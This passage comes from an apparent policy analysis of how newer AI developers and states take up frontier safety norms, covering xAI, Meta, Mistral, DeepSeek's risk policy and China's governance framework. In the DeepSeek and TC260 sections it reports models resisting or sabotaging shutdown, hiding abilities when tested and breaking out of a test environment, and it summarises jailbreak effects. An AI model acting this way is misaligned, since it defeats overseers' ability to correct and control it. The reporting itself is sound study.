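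Part of the June text looks copied. xAI says it reviews the "risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and builds in appropriate safety margins, but it never sets out any tiers. The Future of Life Institute quotes nearly the same sentence from a compliance document that Anthropic published in March 2026, and Anthropic does define its tiers. xAI need not have copied from Anthropic, since both companies may have been following the EU code, which requires tiers. Either way, the missing tiers are what one would expect if xAI had borrowed the wording without doing the work behind it.

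xAI's system cards improved in timing after June. Musk had announced that Grok 4.5 would be open to the public on 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and the card is dated 14 July. The card for Grok 4.6 carries the model's launch date, 12 August. xAI corrected several results in it five days later, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. In a little over a year, the company had gone from no card at launch to a card on the same day.

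The content of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is less reassuring. xAI writes that the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. It calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "solid but sub-threshold" without giving the threshold, and its June framework contains no number to compare with the results. The index had criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could automate AI research, a capability OpenAI tracks as a danger. xAI included such a test in the Grok 4.5 card but presented a high score as an achievement.

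xAI also uses the card to criticise its rivals' restraint. It advertises that Grok never quietly hands a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic's Fable 5 does with some risky requests. It places Anthropic's Opus 4.8 last in a chart of hacking ability, with a score of zero, and explains in a note that the model had refused the tasks. Cards like this give xAI standing with customers who dislike refusals, a different audience from the safety researchers who first asked for system cards.

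SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, launched Grok 4.7 in September and again drew attention to its safeguards. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model set a record on HackerBench, which xAI itself wrote to test whether a model blocks malicious hacking requests. The result may be accurate, but it's weak evidence until someone outside the company reproduces it.

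Outsiders know little about the work behind these documents, and what they do know is mostly bad. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In December 2025, xAI promised protection from retaliation to employees who reported breaches of its framework. In June 2026, a former engineer alleged, in a claim no court has tested, that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

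The reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. New Mexico has since sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok made such images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If true, the allegations would show that xAI had neglected a more familiar danger than the mass-casualty risks that safety frameworks mainly cover, but they would not prove that it broke its own framework. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with none of the requests for such material in its tests, but the model mainly produces text and was not yet in xAI's consumer apps at the time.

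### Meta's longer framework

Meta published its first framework at the Paris deadline in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. It revised that framework in July 2025. On 7 April 2026 it issued a second, fuller framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Meta identifies the catastrophes it wants to prevent, then assesses how much a model would contribute to each. It rates the risk "high" if releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It rates the risk "critical" if continued development could do so, or if the released model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, Meta first tests the model on simple challenges. If the model scores low enough, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, it runs harder tests. For loss of control,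 Meta considers both the model's ability to misbehave and its tendency to do so.

This is Meta's own approach rather than a copy of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which is some evidence of persuasion. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Meta's threat analysis and additional testing. They also thought the company had begun to take advanced AI risks more seriously after a change of leadership. New managers may therefore have brought the norms to Meta, and their own views could have changed long before or not at all.

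Calculation better explains other parts of Meta's record. Meta gives no specific thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which the reviewers considered a severe threat, and gives its board no power over releases. It has also weakened its commitment to pause, as the three incumbents have. The reviewers found its whistleblower policy reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Meta also had a legal reason to write more, because the April framework came after California's law took effect and before the start of EU fines.

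Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggests that the company would rather design its own commitments than accept a regulator's version. If it had mainly wanted European officials' approval, signing would have been the easier choice. However, Meta may have objected to the code's chapters on transparency or copyright rather than to its safety rules.

The main change since June is the White House accord, under which Meta is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The reviewers had found no audit of Meta's framework, so an auditor with real access would close one of the clearest gaps. Meta has also promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, with test results showing how well the model follows it. When the index closed, it had not done so for its flagship model, Muse Spark. Publishing poor results would be better evidence of Meta's conviction than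 revising its framework again.

### Mistral signs but does not publish

Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. It has gone further than xAI, and much further than Meta, by signing the whole EU code.

The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so Mistral may have submitted one without publishing it. That would satisfy the regulator but not the Seoul pledge, which requires publication. A count of public frameworks could therefore understate how many European developers have written.

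Little other evidence supports the generous reading. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, and its reviewers found almost no tests for dangerous capabilities to assess. Mistral's models also did badly on ordinary safety benchmarks, which don't depend on whether a company writes policies. The reviewers described Mistral's leaders as the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies.

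Those views suggest that Mistral rejects the norm, but a principled objector would be unlikely to sign two sets of commitments based on it. A company seeking status would typically at least produce the visible document, which Mistral has not done. It may have signed because it wanted good relations with the governments that organised the pledge and drafted the code, and those governments have so far asked for little more than a signature. If Mistral responds mainly to penalties, it should start to document more now that the EU can fine it.

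### The three companies on the four questions

| Question | xAI | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it adopt a framework? | before the Paris summit deadline had long passed; later versions just before laws took effect | at the Paris deadline; a fuller one in April 2026 | none public by June 2026 |
| Did it copy or rework the practice? | replaced its own numbers with legal wording | reworked it | no public text to judge |
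| Does it do costly or unseen work? | little sign of it | some additional testing; poor treatment of critics | little sign of it |
| What did it do as incumbents loosened their pledges? | promised more on paper as EU fines approached | loosened its pause commitment too | had no published pledge to loosen |

xAI's record fits the view that newcomers respond to law better than any of the others. The last question provides the best evidence, because xAI strengthened one of its promises shortly before EU fines began, although the incumbents had weakened theirs. The near-empty reference to risk tiers suggests some copying as well, though what it copied was mostly the language of compliance.

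Meta is harder to classify. Its reworked text and additional tests suggest persuasion, while its timing and weaker pause commitment suggest imitation or calculation. Because Meta is a late adopter, even a complete change of mind would be little evidence about newcomers. The case for socialization of any kind is weakest for Mistral. Checkel's first type requires a company at least to play the role its group expects, and Mistral had not yet published the document that most identifies a company as a frontier developer.

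None of the three companies provides good evidence that a newcomer has internalized the norm. But the evidence about resource-intensive work that outsiders don't see is thin and comes largely from critics and former employees, so better information could change this conclusion, especially for Mistral.

### Laboratories founded by the incumbents' former staff

Three younger laboratories offer a more direct test of socialization because their founders had worked for the incumbents. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Thinking Machines Lab, which John Schulman joined in 2025, drew many of its first staff from OpenAI. Two former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI. None of the three is on METR's list of twelve developers with published frameworks.

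Their founders must have known about these practices. If researchers who change jobs reliably brought the norm with them, at least one of these companies might have published a policy early. But a company that has not released a frontier model has few results to report, and it may be running careful tests in private. The Future of Life Institute does not grade such companies, because it selects companies mainly by the performance of their released models.

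The most informative case would be if one of the three companies released a frontier model while its revenue was still below California's threshold and it sold nothing in Europe. If it published a framework and a full system card under those conditions, neither California's law nor the EU's would explain why.

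## Chinese developers from the 2024 pledges to DeepSeek's 2026 policy

Chinese developers mostly stayed away from the summits where the incumbents spread their practices. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was the only one to sign the pledges at Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.ai joined later, but none of the three had published a safety framework by November 2025. In December 2026, DeepSeek published one of the most detailed Chinese safety policies so far. It had not signed the Seoul pledges, but it had signed a similar set in China.

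### The Seoul promises without the red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the government. The commitments address many of the same topics as the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | assign roles and enough resources, and keep internal oversight under review | set up a safety team and a system for managing risk |
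| Testing | assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | test models before release, including by red-teaming |
| Thresholds | publish the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | no such clause |
| Crossing a threshold | follow a set procedure and, in the extreme case, stop | no such clause |
| Security | protect unreleased model weights | protect data, software and hardware |
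| Openness | report publicly, unless this would add to the risk or reveal trade secrets | disclose safety practices |
| Research | keep investing in ways to assess and reduce risk | support research on the safety of frontier systems |

The Chinese signatories promised to test their models but did not have to decide in advance which results would stop a launch. METR found a similar but milder pattern among Western latecomers, which accepted oversight more readily than conditions under which they would halt.

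The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, hoped that voluntary promises like Seoul's would eventually lead to an informal consensus across the industry. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had moved close to such a consensus on staffing, testing and disclosure, though most had signed nothing abroad. This is weak evidence that they were persuaded, since the alliance could draw on the Seoul text and a Chinese company has good reasons to sign what a government-linked body asks it to sign.

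In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework that any developer could adopt. It supplied the missing red lines, along with yellow lines that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend deployment or development. The two organisations also tested recent models from several countries and found that none crossed a red line.

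To set a red line, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it would enable them to do. For example, a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses is more dangerous as a free download than when offered through a service that checks its users. It is also more dangerous when used by a trained group with a laboratory than by a curious teenager.

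The framework let Chinese companies adopt thresholds without citing OpenAI or Anthropic, which is how Acharya expects localization to work. But it was voluntary, and following a template is a much greater burden on a developer than publishing one is on its writers.

### 857 releases and 31 sets of results

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, counted 857 Chinese model releases up to September 2026. Developers had published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and had done so by launch for only nine. Chinese developers had therefore barely adopted the practice of releasing a system card with the model by that date.

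The 3.6% figure overstates the gap, because the count of all releases includes many small models and minor variants that no incumbent would treat as frontier systems either. If only 100 of the 857 models were close to the frontier, and all 31 sets of results belonged to those, developers would have reported on 31% of them, and on 9% by launch, which is still poor.

Some developers may also have tested models without publishing the results. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao add that the evaluation's scope and date remained unknown. They attribute the secrecy to Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

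If the report was accurate, DeepSeek did some safety work internally but published no safety document, the reverse of the usual decoupling, in which a company publishes a policy without doing the work. The lack of publication still counts against DeepSeek on transparency, because the company had promised in December 2024 to disclose its safety practices. Outsiders also could not see the evaluation, so it may have been anything from a thorough study to brief testing.

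### The autumn of 2026

Four other Chinese companies then took visible steps. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, published an 81-page system card that included outside tests. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, reduced a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Zhipu released a model in stages, and Alibaba added guardrails. Guancha's *DeepSeek Spells Out for the First Time When It Will Not Open-Source* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent had announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of releasing open weights.

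These measures differ in how well they suit open weights. Guardrails that filter requests on a company's servers don't cover copies of the model that people download and run themselves. Reducing a capability in the model itself affects those copies too, although someone with enough skill and computing power may be able to train the ability back in. Staged release helps most if the hosted version comes first, because the developer can then find and fix problems before releasing the weights. People who run the model can learn from a system card what protection they need to add, although the card doesn't restrict anyone.

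Of these steps, weakening a model's hacking ability requires the largest commercial sacrifice. Companies buy models to find flaws in their own software, and the skills needed for defence and attack overlap. A developer that removes some of those skills gives up an advantage with customers who compare models on coding and security tasks. This makes the step better evidence of concern than another signed pledge would be, but the evidence is weaker if the company removed little ability or only skills that few customers used.

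A company copying a Western framework wholesale would have given biological weapons at least as much attention as cyberattacks. The evidence of danger had changed most for cyberattacks in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Persuasion would explain the emphasis on cyberattacks, but so would pressure, because hacking threatens the Chinese state's own systems. The companies may also have been copying one another, since open-weight developers in the same country have more in common with each other than with Anthropic.

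### What DeepSeek published

On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek added the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" to the transparency section of its website. Guancha reported that the document was gone by the next day but gave no reason for its removal. Users had already saved copies, and Chinese journalists had described the contents in detail.

DeepSeek opens its policy by reaffirming that it will keep releasing open weights. According to *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* (Cheng, 2026), DeepSeek's reasons are that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect a model, let users keep control of their data, and reduce dependence on a single provider. The company says it aims to preserve these benefits while managing the risks, and it rejects the idea that openness is itself a risk.

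The policy covers four dangers:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** A model might make it easier to design, obtain, release or use them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have major consequences.
- **Loss of control.** People might no longer be able to steer a model, change it or switch it off.

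DeepSeek treats a model's inclinations, as well as its capabilities, as a source of danger. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Issues AI Risk Management Policy*, notes that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. DeepSeek's testers therefore ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

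DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and programming interface, and a model approved for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek's staff must test the model in all four areas with the service's safeguards switched off, because anyone who downloads it could run it that way.

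### How the three levels work

DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference groups: the strongest models that anyone can already download, and the world's leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It compares them separately in each area of risk, not by overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

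Let c be the new model's capability in one area, o the capability of the best open-weight model, and f the level of the leading controlled models, with o below f. The levels are then:

| Level | Condition | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | c < o | pass the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ c < f | carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
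| L3 | c ≥ f | show a documented safety margin below the red line and obtain the committee's approval |

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best controlled model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is at L1, one that scores 65 is at L2, and one that scores 82 is at L3. If a model is at L1 for biological weapons but L3 for hacking, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights until it has dealt with the hacking risk.

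For a model at L2, DeepSeek's policy is to prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which nobody can undo by switching off a filter afterwards. The red-line analysis uses version 2.0 of the Shanghai and Concordia framework, with five red lines across the four areas. It covers the same three factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do.

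DeepSeek's staff also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record how uncertain they are. They note how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and together with others. If they consider the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead, and may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026).

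The use of reference models has a reasonable basis, because a weaker model probably adds little if people can already download a more dangerous one. But the thresholds rise when competitors release higher-scoring models. In the example above, if another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's 65-point model drops from L2 to L1 without having changed. If OpenAI then launches a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's 82-point model drops from L3 to L2.

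One careless developer could therefore relax the requirements for everyone who uses such a policy. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals have released. DeepSeek's red lines are also absolute, but a model at L1 is exempt from the red-line analysis. The duty to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk may correct some of this, if staff use it to argue for caution.

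The levels would not have restricted DeepSeek's recent flagship either. In late November, Concordia published a safety evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. *DeepSeek Without Guardrails* (Fan, 2026) reports that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. If DeepSeek's own measurements agreed, the model would be at L1 throughout, and the company could release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

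### The committee and what stays private

An ethics committee supervises the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews.

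That separation gives testers some protection from colleagues who have a launch date to meet. But the committee that decides on releases includes product and operations staff, and all its members work for the company. Nobody outside the company can veto a release, which is also true at OpenAI. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no equivalent of OpenAI's board committee.

DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model. It says each card will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the decision to release the model. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, it will no longer belong to the large majority in SemiAnalysis's count.

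However, DeepSeek may keep the most important document private. It must keep an internal record of the safety margin that justifies releasing an L3 model, but it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits. Outsiders could read on a model card that the margin was sufficient but be unable to check how large it was or who had disagreed. Guancha also asks how much of the company's decision-making outsiders will be able to see, and what the company will do when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

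### Where the wording came from

Several parts of DeepSeek's policy closely resemble the EU's Code of Practice. *DeepSeek Sets a Threshold for Open Source* (Zhao, 2026) summarises the policy's definition of loss of control, which lists self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI without human direction. The Code lists the same seven in the same order. It also names the same four areas of risk, though it adds radiological and nuclear weapons, and defines manipulation in similar terms.

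Two companies are very unlikely to produce the same list of seven by chance, even if both independently worry about deception. Someone at DeepSeek, or whoever wrote the text DeepSeek used, was working from the European code. Concordia may have been the intermediary, since its framework has to cover the same risks.

DeepSeek's "AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee" seems to come from China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology, which require such committees to have at least seven members and a chair. Its name and size both follow those rules. The red lines come from Shanghai and Beijing. The separate assessment of downloads and hosted services, with its two reference groups, best fits DeepSeek's own business and probably took the most original thought.

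DeepSeek therefore copied in some places and reworked in others. Emulation or an attempt to satisfy a regulator could explain the borrowed definitions. The tests without safeguards are harder to explain that way because they address a problem most incumbents don't have. Someone at DeepSeek, or advising it, must have considered what happens to safeguards when outsiders download the model.

### Did evidence change DeepSeek's mind?

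DeepSeek's stated reason is consistent with persuasion. Its policy cites a growing body of research suggesting that the most advanced models may be able to cause systemic harm, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek Issues AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026). Any company would say this whatever its motive, so the order of events is better evidence. DeepSeek reportedly evaluated its models privately by September 2025, then commissioned Concordia, and published a policy only afterwards. This is roughly the order we would expect if its own tests had persuaded it.

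Concordia's work also produced findings that DeepSeek could learn from. According to Fan, skilled attempts to get around the model's safety training lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights do not automatically get that protection. Concordia also found that the model sometimes interfered with attempts to shut it down, and did so less often with guardrails on. It warned that a model with low capability may still be risky once it is in use.

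An engineer could conclude from these results that tests should include the unprotected model. DeepSeek's leaders are less likely to have concluded that catastrophe was near, because Concordia judged that the model could not yet carry out a complete attack on a real online target by itself. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which makes some of the reassuring results less reliable.

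Concordia had unusual influence for an outside organisation. It co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, and DeepSeek then paid it to test a model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms protect the evaluation better than an ordinary consultancy contract would, though an evaluator may still want to be hired again.

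DeepSeek's relationship with Concordia meets several of Johnston's conditions for persuasion, because the contact was technical, Concordia is Chinese and, to judge by the policy, the contact was probably repeated. The relationship also fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation, in which consultants carry the same practices from one organisation to the next. DeepSeek's staff have not said what they thought before and after working with Concordia. Knowing this would help to distinguish persuasion from imitation.

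### Critics abroad and officials at home

Foreign governments had been criticising DeepSeek since its breakthrough in January 2025. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea soon blocked its app or banned it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. American agencies later accused it of distillation. A company facing such criticism might well publish a safety policy to improve its standing.

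The policy's contents suggest that these critics had only a limited effect. The four dangers do not include censorship, and the policy does not respond to the accusation about distillation. DeepSeek indirectly answers one worry by arguing that people who run a model on their own machines keep control of their data. But if it had written the policy mainly to win over hostile governments, it would have said more about their complaints. Terman's research also gives reason to expect defiance when the critics are rivals.

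Engineers and researchers who admire open models are a more plausible audience. Many developers reacted to the policy by worrying that DeepSeek would stop publishing its weights, and DeepSeek may have put its commitment to openness at the beginning because it expected this worry. DeepSeek removed the document within a day, which is odd for a company seeking attention, though it might have needed to correct something.

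Foreign law explains DeepSeek's policy better than foreign criticism does. The EU's rules apply to open-weight developers once their models are powerful enough, and the European definitions in the policy suggest that DeepSeek's lawyers had the code in mind. However, the company published the policy four months after EU fines began, and a European regulator might not accept a policy that keeps the margin for the most dangerous models private.

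Chinese officials have more power over DeepSeek than European officials do. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force developers to close their models, but the open releases continued. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping called for both in one speech in July 2026. DeepSeek's policy suits such a government because it supports open weights and also gives the company a procedure for withholding them. Since the government could still favor either openness or control, DeepSeek has good reason to prepare for both.

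The domestic explanation accounts for the committee and for DeepSeek's choice of a framework from a state-backed institute. It doesn't account for the company's decision to compare its models with two reference groups and publish the result, since no known Chinese rule required either step. Officials may have requested these steps in private, as they often do, and the public record would look the same if they had.

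### Why a safety policy could pay

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to decide when it would stop giving models away. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. The model developers give the weights away, sell products around them, and profit from customers' dependence. That strategy works best for a company trying to catch up, because free models win users from stronger competitors.

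A company that reaches the frontier has less need to publish its weights. If DeepSeek had the best model in the world, it could charge for access, and publishing the weights would let every rival offer the same model more cheaply. L3 would apply at exactly this point. The policy would let DeepSeek keep its best models on its own paid service and cite safety as the reason. DeepSeek may also have had new investors to consider. Liu's outlet, Yicai, reported in November on a very large funding round with 31 backers, in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control.

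This explanation is speculative, and the strong language about open weights counts against it. But it does show why a restriction on releasing weights would be weaker evidence of conviction than it first appears. Most developers lose money by holding back a model, while an open-weight developer that has caught up could profit from holding back its weights.

DeepSeek's policy gives some support to the view that newcomers reject the norms. The company did not agree that openness is dangerous in itself, and it took its red lines from Chinese institutions instead of the incumbents. But it kept the core of the norm, so its policy resembles Acharya's localization more than rejection. A sceptic would reply that the policy let DeepSeek carry on as before, since its latest evaluated flagship would apparently pass at L1. Both readings will fit the evidence until DeepSeek builds a model that the stricter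 levels cover.

The evidence suggests that a mixture of domestic pressure and imitation explains the form of the policy. Persuasion most likely explains the tests without safeguards, because they add work and were not an obvious thing to copy. The commercial motive could become more important when DeepSeek has a frontier model to sell.

### What the dates can show

Almost every explanation predicted that DeepSeek would publish its policy when it did. On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages risk throughout a model's life and disclosed that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Concordia's evaluation came out about a week later. On 30 November, Amodei proposed his speed limit, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. Liu presents DeepSeek's policy against this background. Alibaba and Tencent had also just announced their own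 measures.

The dates rule out a few simple explanations for DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek cannot have drafted a 12-page policy and set up a committee in response to Amodei's proposal of three days earlier. Concordia's published findings are also an unlikely trigger, although DeepSeek may have seen preliminary results. DeepSeek had hired Concordia before anyone knew what the evaluation would show, so it was already willing to let outsiders examine its model. The Paris deadline doesn't explain the timing either, because it had passed 22 months before.

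The timing of DeepSeek's policy cannot establish what caused it, because several possible causes built up over the same months. Through 2026, models became better at hacking, European fines began, Chinese officials talked more about control, and other Chinese developers became more careful. Any of these could have led DeepSeek to start drafting in the summer. The publication date may only reflect how long its lawyers needed. Even a well-timed announcement by a rival might have affected only which week DeepSeek published.

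DeepSeek's next flagship release will provide better evidence. The company has promised a card confirming that it followed the policy, and outsiders can check whether the card appears at launch and includes results for the unprotected model. If the model reaches L3 and DeepSeek withholds only the weights, commercial interest will explain the decision just as well as safety. Commercial interest would be a much weaker explanation if DeepSeek also kept the model off its own paid service while competitors sold something comparable.

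## Whether late-entering states take up the norms

Late-entering states have mostly endorsed the frontier safety norms but have done much less to follow them. A government can declare that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which takes almost no effort. It can fund a body that tests models, which takes money, skilled staff and access to the models. It can also require developers to test their models and act on the results, which may slow an industry it wants to promote. China, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all made the declaration, but they differ greatly on government-funded testing and on requirements for developers.

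### From Bletchley to ten institutes

All five countries were among the 28 that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain's decision to invite China was controversial, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

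At Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU signed a further declaration and became the core of a network of government safety institutes. South Korea signed, but China, India and the two Gulf states did not. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the signatories as "geopolitically reasonably aligned". This arrangement made cooperation easier, but it gave Chinese officials less of the repeated expert contact that Johnston found makes persuasion more likely.

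A safety institute is a state-backed technical body that works to reduce AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit, and ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025. The institutes spread quickly, as did the national science bureaucracies that UNESCO promoted. A government that only wants to look like a responsible AI power can announce an institute without giving it money, staff or access to models.

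Britain's institute has all three. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the government announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute. In December 2025 the institute published findings from its tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The American institute also tests models from companies in its own country.

Several later institutes are much less substantial. Canada, France and India divided the work among existing organisations instead of creating new ones. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A network of existing organisations can do serious work if its members have the right staff and computing power, but a government can announce one without funding them.

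Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar pattern when they compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This could be decoupling, or governments may set up offices first and need longer to learn how to test models. Zeng Yi, one of the study's two leaders, also helped build China's institute, so he was partly assessing a field he had shaped.

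### China's institute does no testing of its own

China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, research bodies under the industry ministry and several other institutions. Its listed address is at Tsinghua.

The association's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models or regulate Chinese developers. Some members do run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which later wrote the red lines that DeepSeek used. Their tests cover both conventional problems, such as outputs that damage China's image, and catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. The association therefore has access to capable staff, but they work for other institutions,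 and no known rule requires a developer to give it a model.

The people behind the association seem to act more from conviction than the government does. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Some of them met foreign colleagues at Bletchley and in the dialogues that Andrew Yao helped to convene. After Britain and the United States created institutes, the scientists could show their own government an example. During 2024 several bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and the government backed a coalition so that it did not have to choose a winner. Singer and colleagues think that these experts are genuinely concerned, but that the government supported them mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

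China's arms control specialists were in a similar position in the 1990s. They had been persuaded, but the leaders they advised were still weighing their interests. But Chinese concern about losing control of AI predates the norms that the incumbents set in 2023. In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is close to the association, had led work on principles with a similar aim by 2019. As Hooghe warned, a newcomer may already hold a value when it joins. Foreign influence is clearer in China's decision to have an institute than in the concern that led to it.

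### Three versions of one framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework advises companies and officials but carries no penalties. Its treatment of loss of control has changed in each edition.

| Version | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|
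| 1.0 (2024) | a possible future danger, listed among ethical risks: AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power over people |
| 2.0 (2025) | one of the framework's general principles |
| 3.0 (2026) | still a general principle, now with reported incidents as evidence |

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. It then describes recent cases in which some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, while others recognised that they were being tested and hid their abilities. In another case, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its test environment and entered real systems, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

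The text is some of the best evidence that official Chinese thinking changed in response to argument and evidence. It became more specific as the evidence did, and it cites the same kinds of behaviour that worry researchers at the incumbents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks before Anthropic's September 2026 warnings drew attention in China.

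The committee also fitted the norm to Chinese priorities. It calls promoting AI innovation the first task and recommends supervised trials that give companies room to make mistakes. It lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This seems to fit Acharya's concept of localization, since the committee joined a foreign norm to a grievance that Chinese officials already had. But its advice does not oblige developers to look for severe dangers or act on them.

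Other parts of the Chinese government have different concerns. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies to help build a national safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not one of these six dimensions, though it may be among the 31 specific risks under them. A company that wants to satisfy this ministry would first work on false statements, data leaks and forbidden content.

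### A warning in the party's journal

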